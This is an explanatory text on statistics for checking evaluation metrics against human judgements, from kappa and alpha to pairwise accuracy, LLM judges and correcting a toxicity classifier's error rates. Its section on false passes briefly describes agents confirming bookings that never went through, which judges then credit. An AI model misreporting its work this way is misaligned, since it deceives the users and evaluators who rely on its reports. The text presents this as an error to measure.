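The Egyptian annotators' higher agreement does not show that they were more careful than the Chinese ones. Agreement is easy when some translations are excellent and others are worthless. When all of them are fairly good, as in Chinese, or nearly all are unusable, as in Maasai, the same amount of random error hides most of the differences. The range of scores does not fully explain agreement, since annotators for Ukrainian reached 0.64 although their averages ran only from 79.8 to 90.3. But agreement measured on outputs of varied quality will usually overstate how reliably annotators can compare two similar systems.

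Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. Serbian has two alphabets, and the competition asked for Cyrillic. Some annotators marked every word of a Latin-script translation as wrong, then gave the segment anywhere from 10 to 90 points. They marked 76.6% of the words in one system's translations as errors, while a researcher who later annotated the same 40 documents marked 14.7%. The forum team could avoid such problems by deciding in advance, for example, whether a friendly insult between two agents counts as toxic.

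### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

Suppose two people each label 1,000 forum posts. One flags 50 as toxic, the other flags 40, and they both flag 25.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| First rater does not flag | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 25 + 935 = 960 posts, or 96%, but someone who flagged nothing would agree with the first rater on 95%. Of the 65 posts that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 25.

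Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged the same number of posts at random. In this case pₑ = 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.914, so κ = (0.96 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.53. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both raters had flagged half the posts and still agreed on 96%, kappa would be 0.92.

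Raw agreement between raters can differ between two sets of ratings even when agreement corrected for chance is nearly the same. In *RealityBench* (2026), people judged whether frames from simulated environments were acceptable. Pairs of raters agreed on 90% of judgements in one environment and 78% in another, but chance-corrected agreement was 0.58 and 0.56.

That study used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

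α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Alpha can give some disagreements more weight than others, so that on a five-point scale a 1 and a 5 count as further apart than a 4 and a 5. It can be calculated even when some ratings are missing. For the two forum raters, alpha is about 0.53 as well.

The intraclass correlation is for scores on a continuous scale. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items:

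ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

Rater variance comes from some people being harsher than others. If the three variances are 40, 20 and 40, the ICC is 0.40. Another version, suitable when only the order of the items matters, leaves out the rater variance and gives 0.50. An ordinary correlation also ignores harshness, so the figures from the translation competition do not show how much annotators differed in harshness.

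Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, explains when to use each measure of agreement. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which extends chance-corrected agreement to larger groups of raters.

| Measure | Who rates | Type of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters for every item | Unordered categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number of raters per item, but not always the same people | Unordered categories |
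| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps allowed | Categories, ordered scales or continuous scores |
| Intraclass correlation | The same raters for every item | Continuous scores |

If the forum team draws three raters for each post from a larger pool, it should use Fleiss' kappa, or alpha if some ratings are missing. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measures of agreement such as these. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, so the share in the whole field may differ.

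### How unreliable ratings limit a metric's score

A perfect metric will not correlate perfectly with ratings that contain random error. If reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that reflects true differences between items, then

observed correlation = correlation with the truth × √reliability

If human ratings have a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect metric can correlate with them at only √0.64 = 0.80. A metric that correlates at 0.60 with those ratings therefore has a correlation of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 with the true scores.

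Averaging several raters raises this ceiling because their random errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters when a single rater has reliability r:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.40, four raters give a reliability of 1.6 / 2.2, or about 0.73. This raises the highest possible correlation from 0.63 to 0.85. Ten raters would raise the reliability only to 0.87, because each extra rater adds less than the one before.

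These formulas help interpret results from the translation competition. If the control task's figure of 0.23 for Chinese holds for the other texts, the average of two annotators has a reliability of about 0.37, and a metric's correlation with that average on individual segments could not be expected to exceed about 0.61. A metric that reached 0.50 would be doing well. The ceiling matters much less for whole systems, because each system's score is an average of almost 400 annotations.

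Both formulas assume that the raters' errors are independent of one another and of the metric's. If every crowd worker prefers literal translations, hiring more of them will not remove this bias, and a metric with the same bias can score above the supposed ceiling.

Averaging can also make a model look better than people when it isn't. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of how well programmers' messages explained their code changes. GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the median of six people's ratings, while the six people had an alpha of 0.69 with one another. But GPT-4 was compared with a median, which is steadier than any one person's ratings. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, alpha was 0.78, slightly higher than GPT-4's.

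Selecting the items on which people disagree is misleading in a similar way. On summaries of code that had divided the raters, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median rating much better than the raters agreed with one another. He and colleagues then put one rater in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater appeared to have about the same advantage as the model.

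### Is disagreement noise or information?

The ceiling calculation treats differences between raters as error. Some of them are, since people get tired and misread things. In simulations in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the decision to allow or block an item based on one person's rating differed from the decision based on the whole population's ratings for 30% of items. Of the changes tested, collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped researchers most in picking a good LLM judge. Averaging more ratings is the right response to this kind of error.

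But some disagreement about toxicity reflects differences between people that averaging should not remove. Kumar and colleagues found some disagreement on 85% of comments, and judgements varied with people's identity and experience. With other factors held constant, the odds that someone called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high if that person identified as LGBTQ+, and 0.78 times as high if they regularly saw others being targeted. If a typical person had a 40% chance of calling a comment toxic, these figures would change it to about 52% and 34%, respectively.

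A majority vote hides such differences. Suppose a fifth of the forum's human readers belong to a group that is often insulted. If 90% of that group and 30% of everyone else find a certain joke toxic, 42% of all readers do. The majority vote of a large enough sample of readers will almost always be "not toxic". Hiring more raters makes that label more certain but doesn't make the team more likely to learn that nearly everyone in the group objects.

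Existing datasets can have this problem. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), Arhin, Baldini and colleagues report that 80% of the annotators of one toxicity dataset identified as white. Of the Black annotators, 17.4% had disagreed with a final label at least once, compared with 12% of the white annotators. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because people who label more texts have more chances to disagree. In another dataset, a single person had contributed to about 28% of the final labels.

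Sometimes one rater can see a case for both answers. Arhin and colleagues relabelled 100 texts from each of three datasets under different assumptions, such as that the author belonged to the group the text mentioned, and the labels often changed. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper, uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one rating is reasonable. If a form allows only "toxic" or "not toxic", a rater who finds both reasonable has to pick one, and the recorded label doesn't show their doubt.

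Making people choose a single answer can affect which metric looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested five LLM judges on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The original form allowed only one answer, so the researchers tried different assumptions about how many of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% and 84%. In both cases, Claude scored higher on ordinary agreement with the original labels.

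Mistral Small's scores are what one would expect from a judge that flags almost everything, so I would not take this result as evidence that it judges better.

But the original labels are not enough to determine which assumption is right. A form that let people tick both answers, or choose "could be either", would have resolved this.

To find out which kind of disagreement it has, the forum team can ask raters to label some posts again a week later, as Arhin and colleagues did with part of their own team. If raters often contradict their earlier labels, the team needs clearer instructions or more ratings. If they stick to their labels but differ by group, the groups really do disagree, and the team should report the share of each group that finds a post toxic. It should also keep the individual ratings, because nobody can recover them from a majority label.

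### When can an LLM supply the reference?

Researchers increasingly use LLM judges in place of human raters. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* with JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets that people had already rated. They gave 11 LLMs the original instructions where these were available. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average agreement with people. The last column shows how well one person agreed with the combined human ratings, where this figure was available.

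| What the raters judged | GPT-4o's kappa | One person's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows instructions better | 0.84 | – |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Toxicity in conversations with a chatbot | 0.49 | – |
| Properties of replies in a conversation | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o would have been a reasonable substitute for a person on the summaries but useless on the conversational replies. Safety was especially difficult. Some models refused to give a rating, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with random ones. But random answers would pull kappa towards zero, so they cannot explain a clearly negative score. The models also agreed better with people on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a concern when evaluating AI systems.

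These models are now old, but the problem persists with newer ones. He et al. tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on ratings of code summaries, programmers' messages and the readability of code. On the full set of items, all three scored significantly below a comparable human rater on every criterion.

Using several LLMs does not guarantee a better reference. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models classified 90 items from an astronomy pilot. Agreement between the two human readers was low, with a kappa of only 0.17. Two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60, but their shared labels were only weakly related to either person's. The human labels were also a poor reference because the readers agreed so little, and the study recommends simplifying the categories before using them to score any judge.

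In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) ask an LLM to damage a good text by a chosen amount, from a harmless paraphrase at level 0 to severe factual errors at level 5. The intended damage serves as the reference, so nobody has to rate the texts. A good metric should give lower scores to the more damaged versions.

To test the method, they ranked metrics by how well each tracked the damage and compared this ranking with one based on human ratings. For questions in Czech and Slovak, the correlation between the two rankings exceeded 0.9 in several set-ups. For summaries, it was 0.04 with one model and 0.83 with another. For translation from English to Czech, it never exceeded 0.5. It was much higher for Czech to Ukrainian, but partly because one family of metrics could not process Cyrillic and was easy to rank last.

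For the forum, a model could rewrite harmless posts with increasingly serious insults. If the classifier failed to score the worst versions higher, the team would know something was wrong. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the test would not check whether the classifier mistakes harmless slang for abuse. Eigler and colleagues also warn that the test becomes circular if the judge being tested also writes the damaged texts.

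As with related translation metrics, a classifier and an LLM judge may agree because they make the same errors, which Caban calls "agreement on distortion." Suppose that 50 of 1,000 forum posts are toxic and another 50 are harmless but full of slang. The classifier and the judge both flag all 100, so their kappa is 1 even though half the flags are wrong. After training, there are still 50 toxic posts, but twice as many harmless slang posts. Both tools now show toxicity rising from 10% to 15%, and each appears to confirm the other.

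Human raters can also share a metric's errors, and Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that people and LLMs may agree because they have similar biases. But the risk is greater with an LLM judge that is related to the classifier or has learned from its scores.

An LLM can reasonably supply the reference judgements if it has already matched suitable human raters on the same property and the same kind of text, and if its errors are not closely related to the metric's. The forum team would therefore still need some human labels. It should collect some of these on posts where the classifier and the LLM agree, because checking only their disagreements would miss every error they share.

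## Which statistics show that a metric tracks human judgements?

Once the forum team has reliable labels for a sample of posts, it can compare them with the classifier's scores. The right statistic depends on what the team wants to claim. Concluding that the agents became more toxic requires agreement at the system level, but reporting a count such as "the agents posted 40 insults last week" requires the classifier to be right about individual posts.

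Suppose people rate the toxicity of five posts from before the agents were trained and five from after, on a scale from 0 to 100. The classifier's scores match the human ratings exactly on the earlier posts, but are 20 points too high on every later post because the agents have started using slang.

| Version | People's ratings | Average | Classifier's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 |
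| After training | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 | 25 | 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 | 45 |

Within each version of the agents, the classifier ranks the posts in the same order as people do. But people find the agents less toxic after training, while the classifier scores them as more toxic. The correlation across all ten posts is still about 0.79, which many papers would report as a success.

A classifier can also rank the two versions correctly while getting the order of the posts within each version backwards. This would happen if it scored the earlier posts 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and the later ones 45, 35, 25, 15, 5, because its averages would still be right.

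### Correlation and outliers

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x is the human score and y the metric's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson's correlation is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it ignores the size of the differences. It therefore harshly penalises a metric that swaps two nearly equal systems, and WMT replaced it with Pearson's correlation in 2014.

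Pearson's correlation can depend heavily on which systems are included. At WMT in 2019, the leading metrics often correlated at about 0.9 with human judgements when the organisers included every system. When they kept only the better systems, the correlation shrank in seven of 18 language pairs, and among the best four systems it was near zero or negative. The metrics seemed able to separate good systems from bad ones, but not to tell the good ones apart.

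In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) offer a less alarming explanation: a correlation over four systems is very unstable. On German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgements on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 on the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. If the best four are about equally good, even the human ranking is partly chance. Mathur and colleagues conclude that there were too few systems to tell whether metrics become less reliable as translations improve.

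They also found that a single very bad system can make a metric look much better than it is, since almost any metric will give that system a low score. The table shows correlations for English to German with all 22 systems and without two outliers. ESIM and YiSi-1 are neural metrics that compare a translation with a reference, and YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source text.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without two outliers |
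|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

With outliers included, YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92, which most reviewers would have accepted, but its scores were not useful for judging the other 20 systems. Removing outliers can also hide failures. On Gujarati to English, most metrics overrated one very weak system, and BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when Mathur and colleagues removed that system. An evaluator should therefore report the correlation both with and without outliers.

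### Pairwise accuracy

Developers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. Pairwise accuracy measures how often a metric gets this right:

accuracy = pairs in which the metric and people favour the same system / all pairs

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, calculated pairwise accuracy from 2.3 million human judgements of sentences translated by 4,380 systems, mostly built at Microsoft. They compared systems only within the same round of human evaluation, which gave 3,344 pairs. They chose accuracy over correlation partly because some metrics, including COMET, have different score ranges for different languages, so a one-point gap can mean different things in different languages.

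| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs where people's ratings differed significantly (p < 0.05) | 1,176 pairs with a very clear difference (p < 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 96.2% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.6% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. COMET was clearly the best of the three metrics, but the choice of pairs mattered as much as the choice of metric, since BLEU did better on the pairs with a significant human difference than COMET did on all pairs. We can infer from the figures that COMET agreed with people on about 70% of the 1,627 pairs without a significant human difference, and BLEU on about 60%. Some of the disagreements on those pairs must be errors in the human ranking.

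A metric can also be less accurate on one type of text than its overall accuracy suggests. On transcripts of parliamentary discussions, chrF got only 57.7% of 78 clear pairs right, while COMET got 93.6%.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy gives a metric no credit for swapping two systems that people can barely tell apart, and full credit for guessing correctly between two systems that it can barely tell apart itself. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) compares how confident the two rankings are. For N systems,

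SPA = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|)

where the sum covers every pair. For each pair, pʰ is a p-value from the human scores and pᵐ is one from the metric's scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 favours neither.

| pʰ | pᵐ | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.57 |
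| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports both soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) and pairwise accuracy for the metrics in the 2025 competition. The two statistics gave nearly the same scores, but SPA sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, while pairwise accuracy sorted them into only 10. SPA is therefore more useful for choosing between metrics.

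They also examined how large a difference in metric scores must be to predict a difference in human ratings. A lead of 0.87 BLEU was usually statistically significant, but it took a lead of 3.0 BLEU to give an 80% chance that human ratings would also differ significantly. A gain of 1.5 BLEU can therefore be statistically significant and still be a poor guide to human ratings.

The forum has only two versions of its agents, which make one pair, so pairwise accuracy can only be 0 or 1. The team could get more pairs by training more versions with different rewards and having people label posts from each. This would be a better test than treating each of the 50 agents as a separate system, because 1,000 labelled posts would provide only ten per agent before training and ten after. If 5% of posts are toxic, most of those groups of ten would contain no toxic posts. A shared habit such as slang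 would also distort all 50 comparisons in the same direction.

### Item-level accuracy and tie calibration

Pairwise accuracy also works on single outputs. For each source text, an evaluator takes every pair of translations and checks whether the metric gives the higher score to the one that people rated higher. Comparing only translations of the same text prevents a metric from doing well just by recognising which texts are hard to translate. The forum team could make a similar comparison by having both versions of its agents reply to the same threads.

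Ties complicate this. People often give two translations the same score, but a metric that produces many decimal places almost never does, so it would be wrong on every pair that people tied. Tie calibration treats two of the metric's scores as equal if they differ by no more than a margin ε, and uses the margin that gives the highest accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs ordered the same way + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

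Suppose people give three translations 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.84, 0.83 and 0.70. With no margin, the metric gets two of the three pairs right. With a margin of 0.05 it gets all three right, and with a margin of 0.20 it ties all three pairs and gets only one right. Calibration would choose a margin like 0.05, because it uses the human ratings to find the margin at which each metric agrees with them best.

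*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that ties are a minor problem at the system level because averages over many translations are rarely equal.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

The table shows average results from 2025 for the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The two Sentinel metrics are designed without necessary information, to reveal which tests a metric can pass without it.

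| Metric | What it uses | System level (SPA) | Item-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity to a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Characters shared with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Neural metric trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
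| Sentinel-cand | Only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems, so GPT-4.1 would be the better choice for a leaderboard. Older metrics that rely on a reference were best at ranking individual translations, so YiSi-1 would be the better choice for picking between two translations. TASER-Ref did well at both kinds of ranking.

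Sentinel-src gives every translation of a text the same score, so it cannot distinguish better systems from worse ones. Its SPA of 0.509 is therefore roughly what a useless metric gets, and is a better baseline than zero for GPT-4.1's 0.849. At the item level, Sentinel-src ties every pair and is right only when people tied them too, so its accuracy implies that people tied about 19% of pairs.

GPT-4.1 probably does not judge translations worse than Sentinel-cand, which sees neither the source nor a reference, despite the item-level results. Lavie and colleagues suggest that the unusually long and difficult texts and the wide range of quality may explain why these results differed from earlier years, but they did not find a definite cause. Another possible cause is that LLM judges tend to give round numbers. If a judge gives 85 to five translations that people scored differently, tie calibration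 cannot separate them, because it can only add ties. Averaging scores over many texts removes the problem at the system level.

The choice of systems and the quality of the references also affected the results. Leaving out translation systems that might have been tuned on metrics raised COMET-22's SPA from 0.709 to 0.770 but barely changed chrF's. YiSi-1's SPA was 0.163 lower in languages where people had ranked the human reference fairly low than in languages where they had ranked it first.

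By 2026, LLM judges led at both levels. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces some of the official results, averaged over eight language pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 at the system level and 0.736 at the item level, compared with 0.890 and 0.601 for chrF and 0.862 and 0.610 for COMET-22.

The item-level figures are not comparable with those from 2025, because WMT had by then switched to Pairwise Difference Pearson. For many pairs of translations, this statistic takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, then calculates Pearson's correlation between the two. Missing a large difference lowers the correlation much more than missing a small one. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), which introduced the statistic, found that it ranked Sentinel metrics lower than other item-level statistics did, but was sensitive to outliers.

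The new statistic should penalize a judge less for giving round numbers, so the 2026 results are consistent with the explanation based on ties, but they do not confirm it because other things changed too. Annotators now saw three translations at once, according to WMT (2026), and the references were edited or selected machine translations, which may have put the older metrics at a disadvantage. The LLMs were also newer.

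### When toxic posts are rare

Raw agreement is as misleading for a classifier as it is for a pair of raters. When 5% of posts are toxic, the forum's classifier, with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, agrees with people on 96.2% of posts. It would agree on almost as many, 95%, if it never flagged anything.

Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are toxic, and recall is another name for sensitivity. In a set of 10,000 posts, 500 of them toxic, the classifier flags 400 toxic posts and 285 others. Its precision is 400/685, or 58%, and its recall is 80%.

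| Share of posts that are toxic | Raw agreement: classifier | Raw agreement: never flagging | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.3% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| 5% | 96.2% | 95% | 58% | 80% |
| 1% | 96.8% | 99% | 21% | 80% |

As toxic posts become rarer, the classifier's raw agreement rises but its precision falls. When 1% of posts are toxic, never flagging anything gives better agreement than using the classifier. The team should not assume that a precision measured on one forum will hold on another, even with the same classifier. When 5% of posts are toxic, the classifier flags 685 posts although only 500 are toxic, so the team would have to correct its count for the classifier's errors.

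The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It comes to 0.68 for the classifier when 5% of posts are toxic. Flagging everything gives a high F1 when positives are common, which is the opposite of raw agreement's weakness. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could detect catastrophic translations, which people had scored below 10 out of 100, using the cut-off that gave each metric its best F1.

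| Rater | F1 for Egyptian Arabic | F1 for Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| A second human annotator | 98% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 73% |
| Sentinel-src | 76% | 8% |

Claude scored similarly on Arabic and Serbian, but its Arabic score is almost no evidence that it can find catastrophic translations. Sentinel-src scored 76% on Arabic without ever seeing a translation. Flagging every translation would achieve the same score if about 61% of them were catastrophic. Such failures were much rarer in Serbian, where Claude's 73% reflects an ability to find them.

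The Matthews correlation coefficient is harder to inflate in either of these ways. It is Pearson's correlation applied to yes-or-no labels, and it uses all four outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of posts correctly flagged and correctly left unflagged, and FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and misses. The forum's classifier scores 0.66 when 5% of posts are toxic, while a classifier that flags everything or nothing scores 0 by convention. WMT chose this coefficient in 2026 for a new task in which metrics must identify error-free translations.

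### False passes in agent evaluation

Benchmarks for agents often use an LLM judge to decide whether an agent completed its task. An agent may write a polite confirmation of a booking that never went through, and a judge that reads only the conversation may believe it. The false-pass rate measures this kind of error:

false-pass rate = failed attempts that the judge passes / all failed attempts

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to lower a judge's false-pass rate on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of a database. They repeatedly revised the judge's written instructions to make its verdicts match the program's. On new tasks, its false-pass rate was 0.115, compared with 0.173 for a judge with generic instructions.

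This is a reduction of about a third in false passes, although the paper describes it as roughly half. The rates match 6 and 9 out of 52, which would give 95% confidence intervals of about 5% to 23% and 9% to 30%. The reduction comes from three attempts, the only ones on which the two judges disagreed, and the judge with the revised instructions was right each time. If the judges were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one about a quarter of the time, which agrees with the reported p-value of 0.248. The study gives good reason to report false passes separately, but it is weak evidence that the revised instructions reduce them.

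Quinn and colleagues treat false passes as the more serious error because they can let a broken agent into use, while wrongly failing a good attempt only leads to a retry. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to release an agent. But in a benchmark, wrongly failing good attempts lowers a system's score and can change the ranking. A judge that fails everything has a false-pass rate of zero, so the rate means little unless the paper reports false fails too.

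The forum's classifier makes the equivalent of a false pass when it leaves a toxic post unflagged. It misses 20% of toxic posts, which is one minus its sensitivity.

### What papers on agents report

Many papers don't report enough for readers to make these comparisons. In Caban's hand-picked sample, 26 of 55 papers reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban coded the papers alone, and three LLMs, but no second person, checked the coding. The four raters reached a high alpha of 0.834, and it is fairly easy to judge whether a paper reports a particular statistic. Caban also found that the measure was unsuitable, incomplete or missing in about 80% of the papers. That finding required more judgement, and the four raters' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

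A benchmark scored by a fixed program has no second rater, so it can be reasonable to leave out a measure of agreement between raters. But readers still need to know what a trivial system would score. Caban cites an evaluation in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

*Hy-MT3* shows how a raw agreement rate can mislead. Tencent compared its LLM judge, TransRubric, with ten professional annotators on 651 pairs of translations. TransRubric preferred the translation with the higher reference rating in 59.91% of pairs, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators achieved. The annotators' average was 54.7%. The reference ratings were an average of the annotators' own scores after experts had revised them, so the comparison may have favoured the annotators.

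If there were no ties, tossing a coin would have scored 50%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, TransRubric scored about 0.20 and the average annotator about 0.09. The annotators were barely better than chance, so beating most of them is not much of an achievement. Many of the translations may have been too close in quality to separate, and pairs with clearer differences would have tested the judge better.

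## How are a metric's scores corrected for its known errors?

The forum's classifier flags about 3% of harmless posts, so roughly three-quarters of the 4% of posts it flagged before training could be harmless. The share of posts a classifier flags is a biased estimate of the share people would call toxic, and scoring more posts does not remove the bias.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

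Let p be the flagged rate, θ the true rate (the share of posts that people would call toxic), Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags consist of toxic posts that the classifier catches and harmless posts that it gets wrong:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1, so the equation simplifies to

p = J × θ + (1 − Sp)

On a forum with no toxic posts, the flagged rate is 1 − Sp. Each percentage point of toxic posts raises it by J points. The forum's classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, so its flagged rate starts at 3% and rises by 0.77 points for each percentage point of toxic posts.

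*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the flagged rate is too high when the true rate θ is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp) and too low when θ is above it. For this classifier that value is 13%, so the flagged rate overstates toxicity on any forum where fewer than 13% of posts are toxic.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

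θ = (p + Sp − 1) / J

The correction changes the forum's flagged rates from 4% before training and 10% after to 1.3% and 9.1%, so the estimated rise is about sevenfold instead of two and a half times. The team's 1,000 labelled posts had a higher share of toxic posts (10%) than the forum, but this doesn't affect the correction because the estimator uses only the error rates within each class. The correction could be wrong, however, if those error rates no longer hold after training.

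### When errors differ between systems

Suppose the team now compares two groups of agents on a forum about video games, where harmless trash talk lowers the classifier's specificity to 0.95. Its sensitivity is still 0.80, so J is 0.75. The classifier flags 8% of the first group's posts, so the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 4%.

The second group is equally toxic but uses more slang, and the classifier's specificity on its posts is only 0.92. The flagged rate is 0.80 × 4% + 0.08 × 96%, or 10.88%. If the team corrects this rate with the first group's error rates, it gets (0.1088 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 7.8%, which makes the second group seem about twice as toxic as the first.

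Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If ΔSe and ΔSp are the second group's sensitivity and specificity minus the first group's, and J comes from the first group, then

bias = (θ × ΔSe − (1 − θ) × ΔSp) / J

For the second group this is 0.96 × 0.03 / 0.75, or 3.8 points. The correction has to divide by J because a classifier with a low J turns differences in true toxicity into small differences in flagged rate. Dividing by J also magnifies any mismatch in the error rates by the same factor. In the table, the specificities stay at 0.95 and 0.92, but the classifier is worse at catching toxic posts in both groups. The true rate is 4% throughout.

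| Sensitivity | J in the first group | Second group's flagged rate | Second group's rate after the first group's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 8.3% | 32.8% |

When toxicity is rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity, because nearly all posts are harmless. A three-point drop in sensitivity would have changed the first row's result by less than 0.2 points.

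The forum team's original claim has the same weakness. If false alarms had risen from 3% to 8% during training, the true rate afterwards would be (0.10 − 0.08) / 0.72, or 2.8%, rather than the 9.1% given by the shared correction.

### Uncertainty from the calibration set

The team doesn't know the classifier's error rates. It estimates them from a calibration set, the posts that both people and the classifier have scored, and a confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

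variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of posts that only the classifier scored, m₀ is the number of harmless posts in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of toxic posts in that set. For the forum, m₀ is 900, m₁ is 100, and n is 10,000 for each period.

| | Corrected rate | 95% interval, treating error rates as known | 95% interval, including calibration |
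|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3% | 0.8% to 1.8% | 0% to 2.8% |
| After training | 9.1% | 8.3% to 9.9% | 7.3% to 10.9% |

About 90% of the variance in the first row comes from the calibration set, so labelling more harmless posts would narrow the interval, while running the classifier on a million more posts would barely change it. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few rates where the two error types cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also propose labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many items of each class to label. This gave narrower intervals for the same number of labels.

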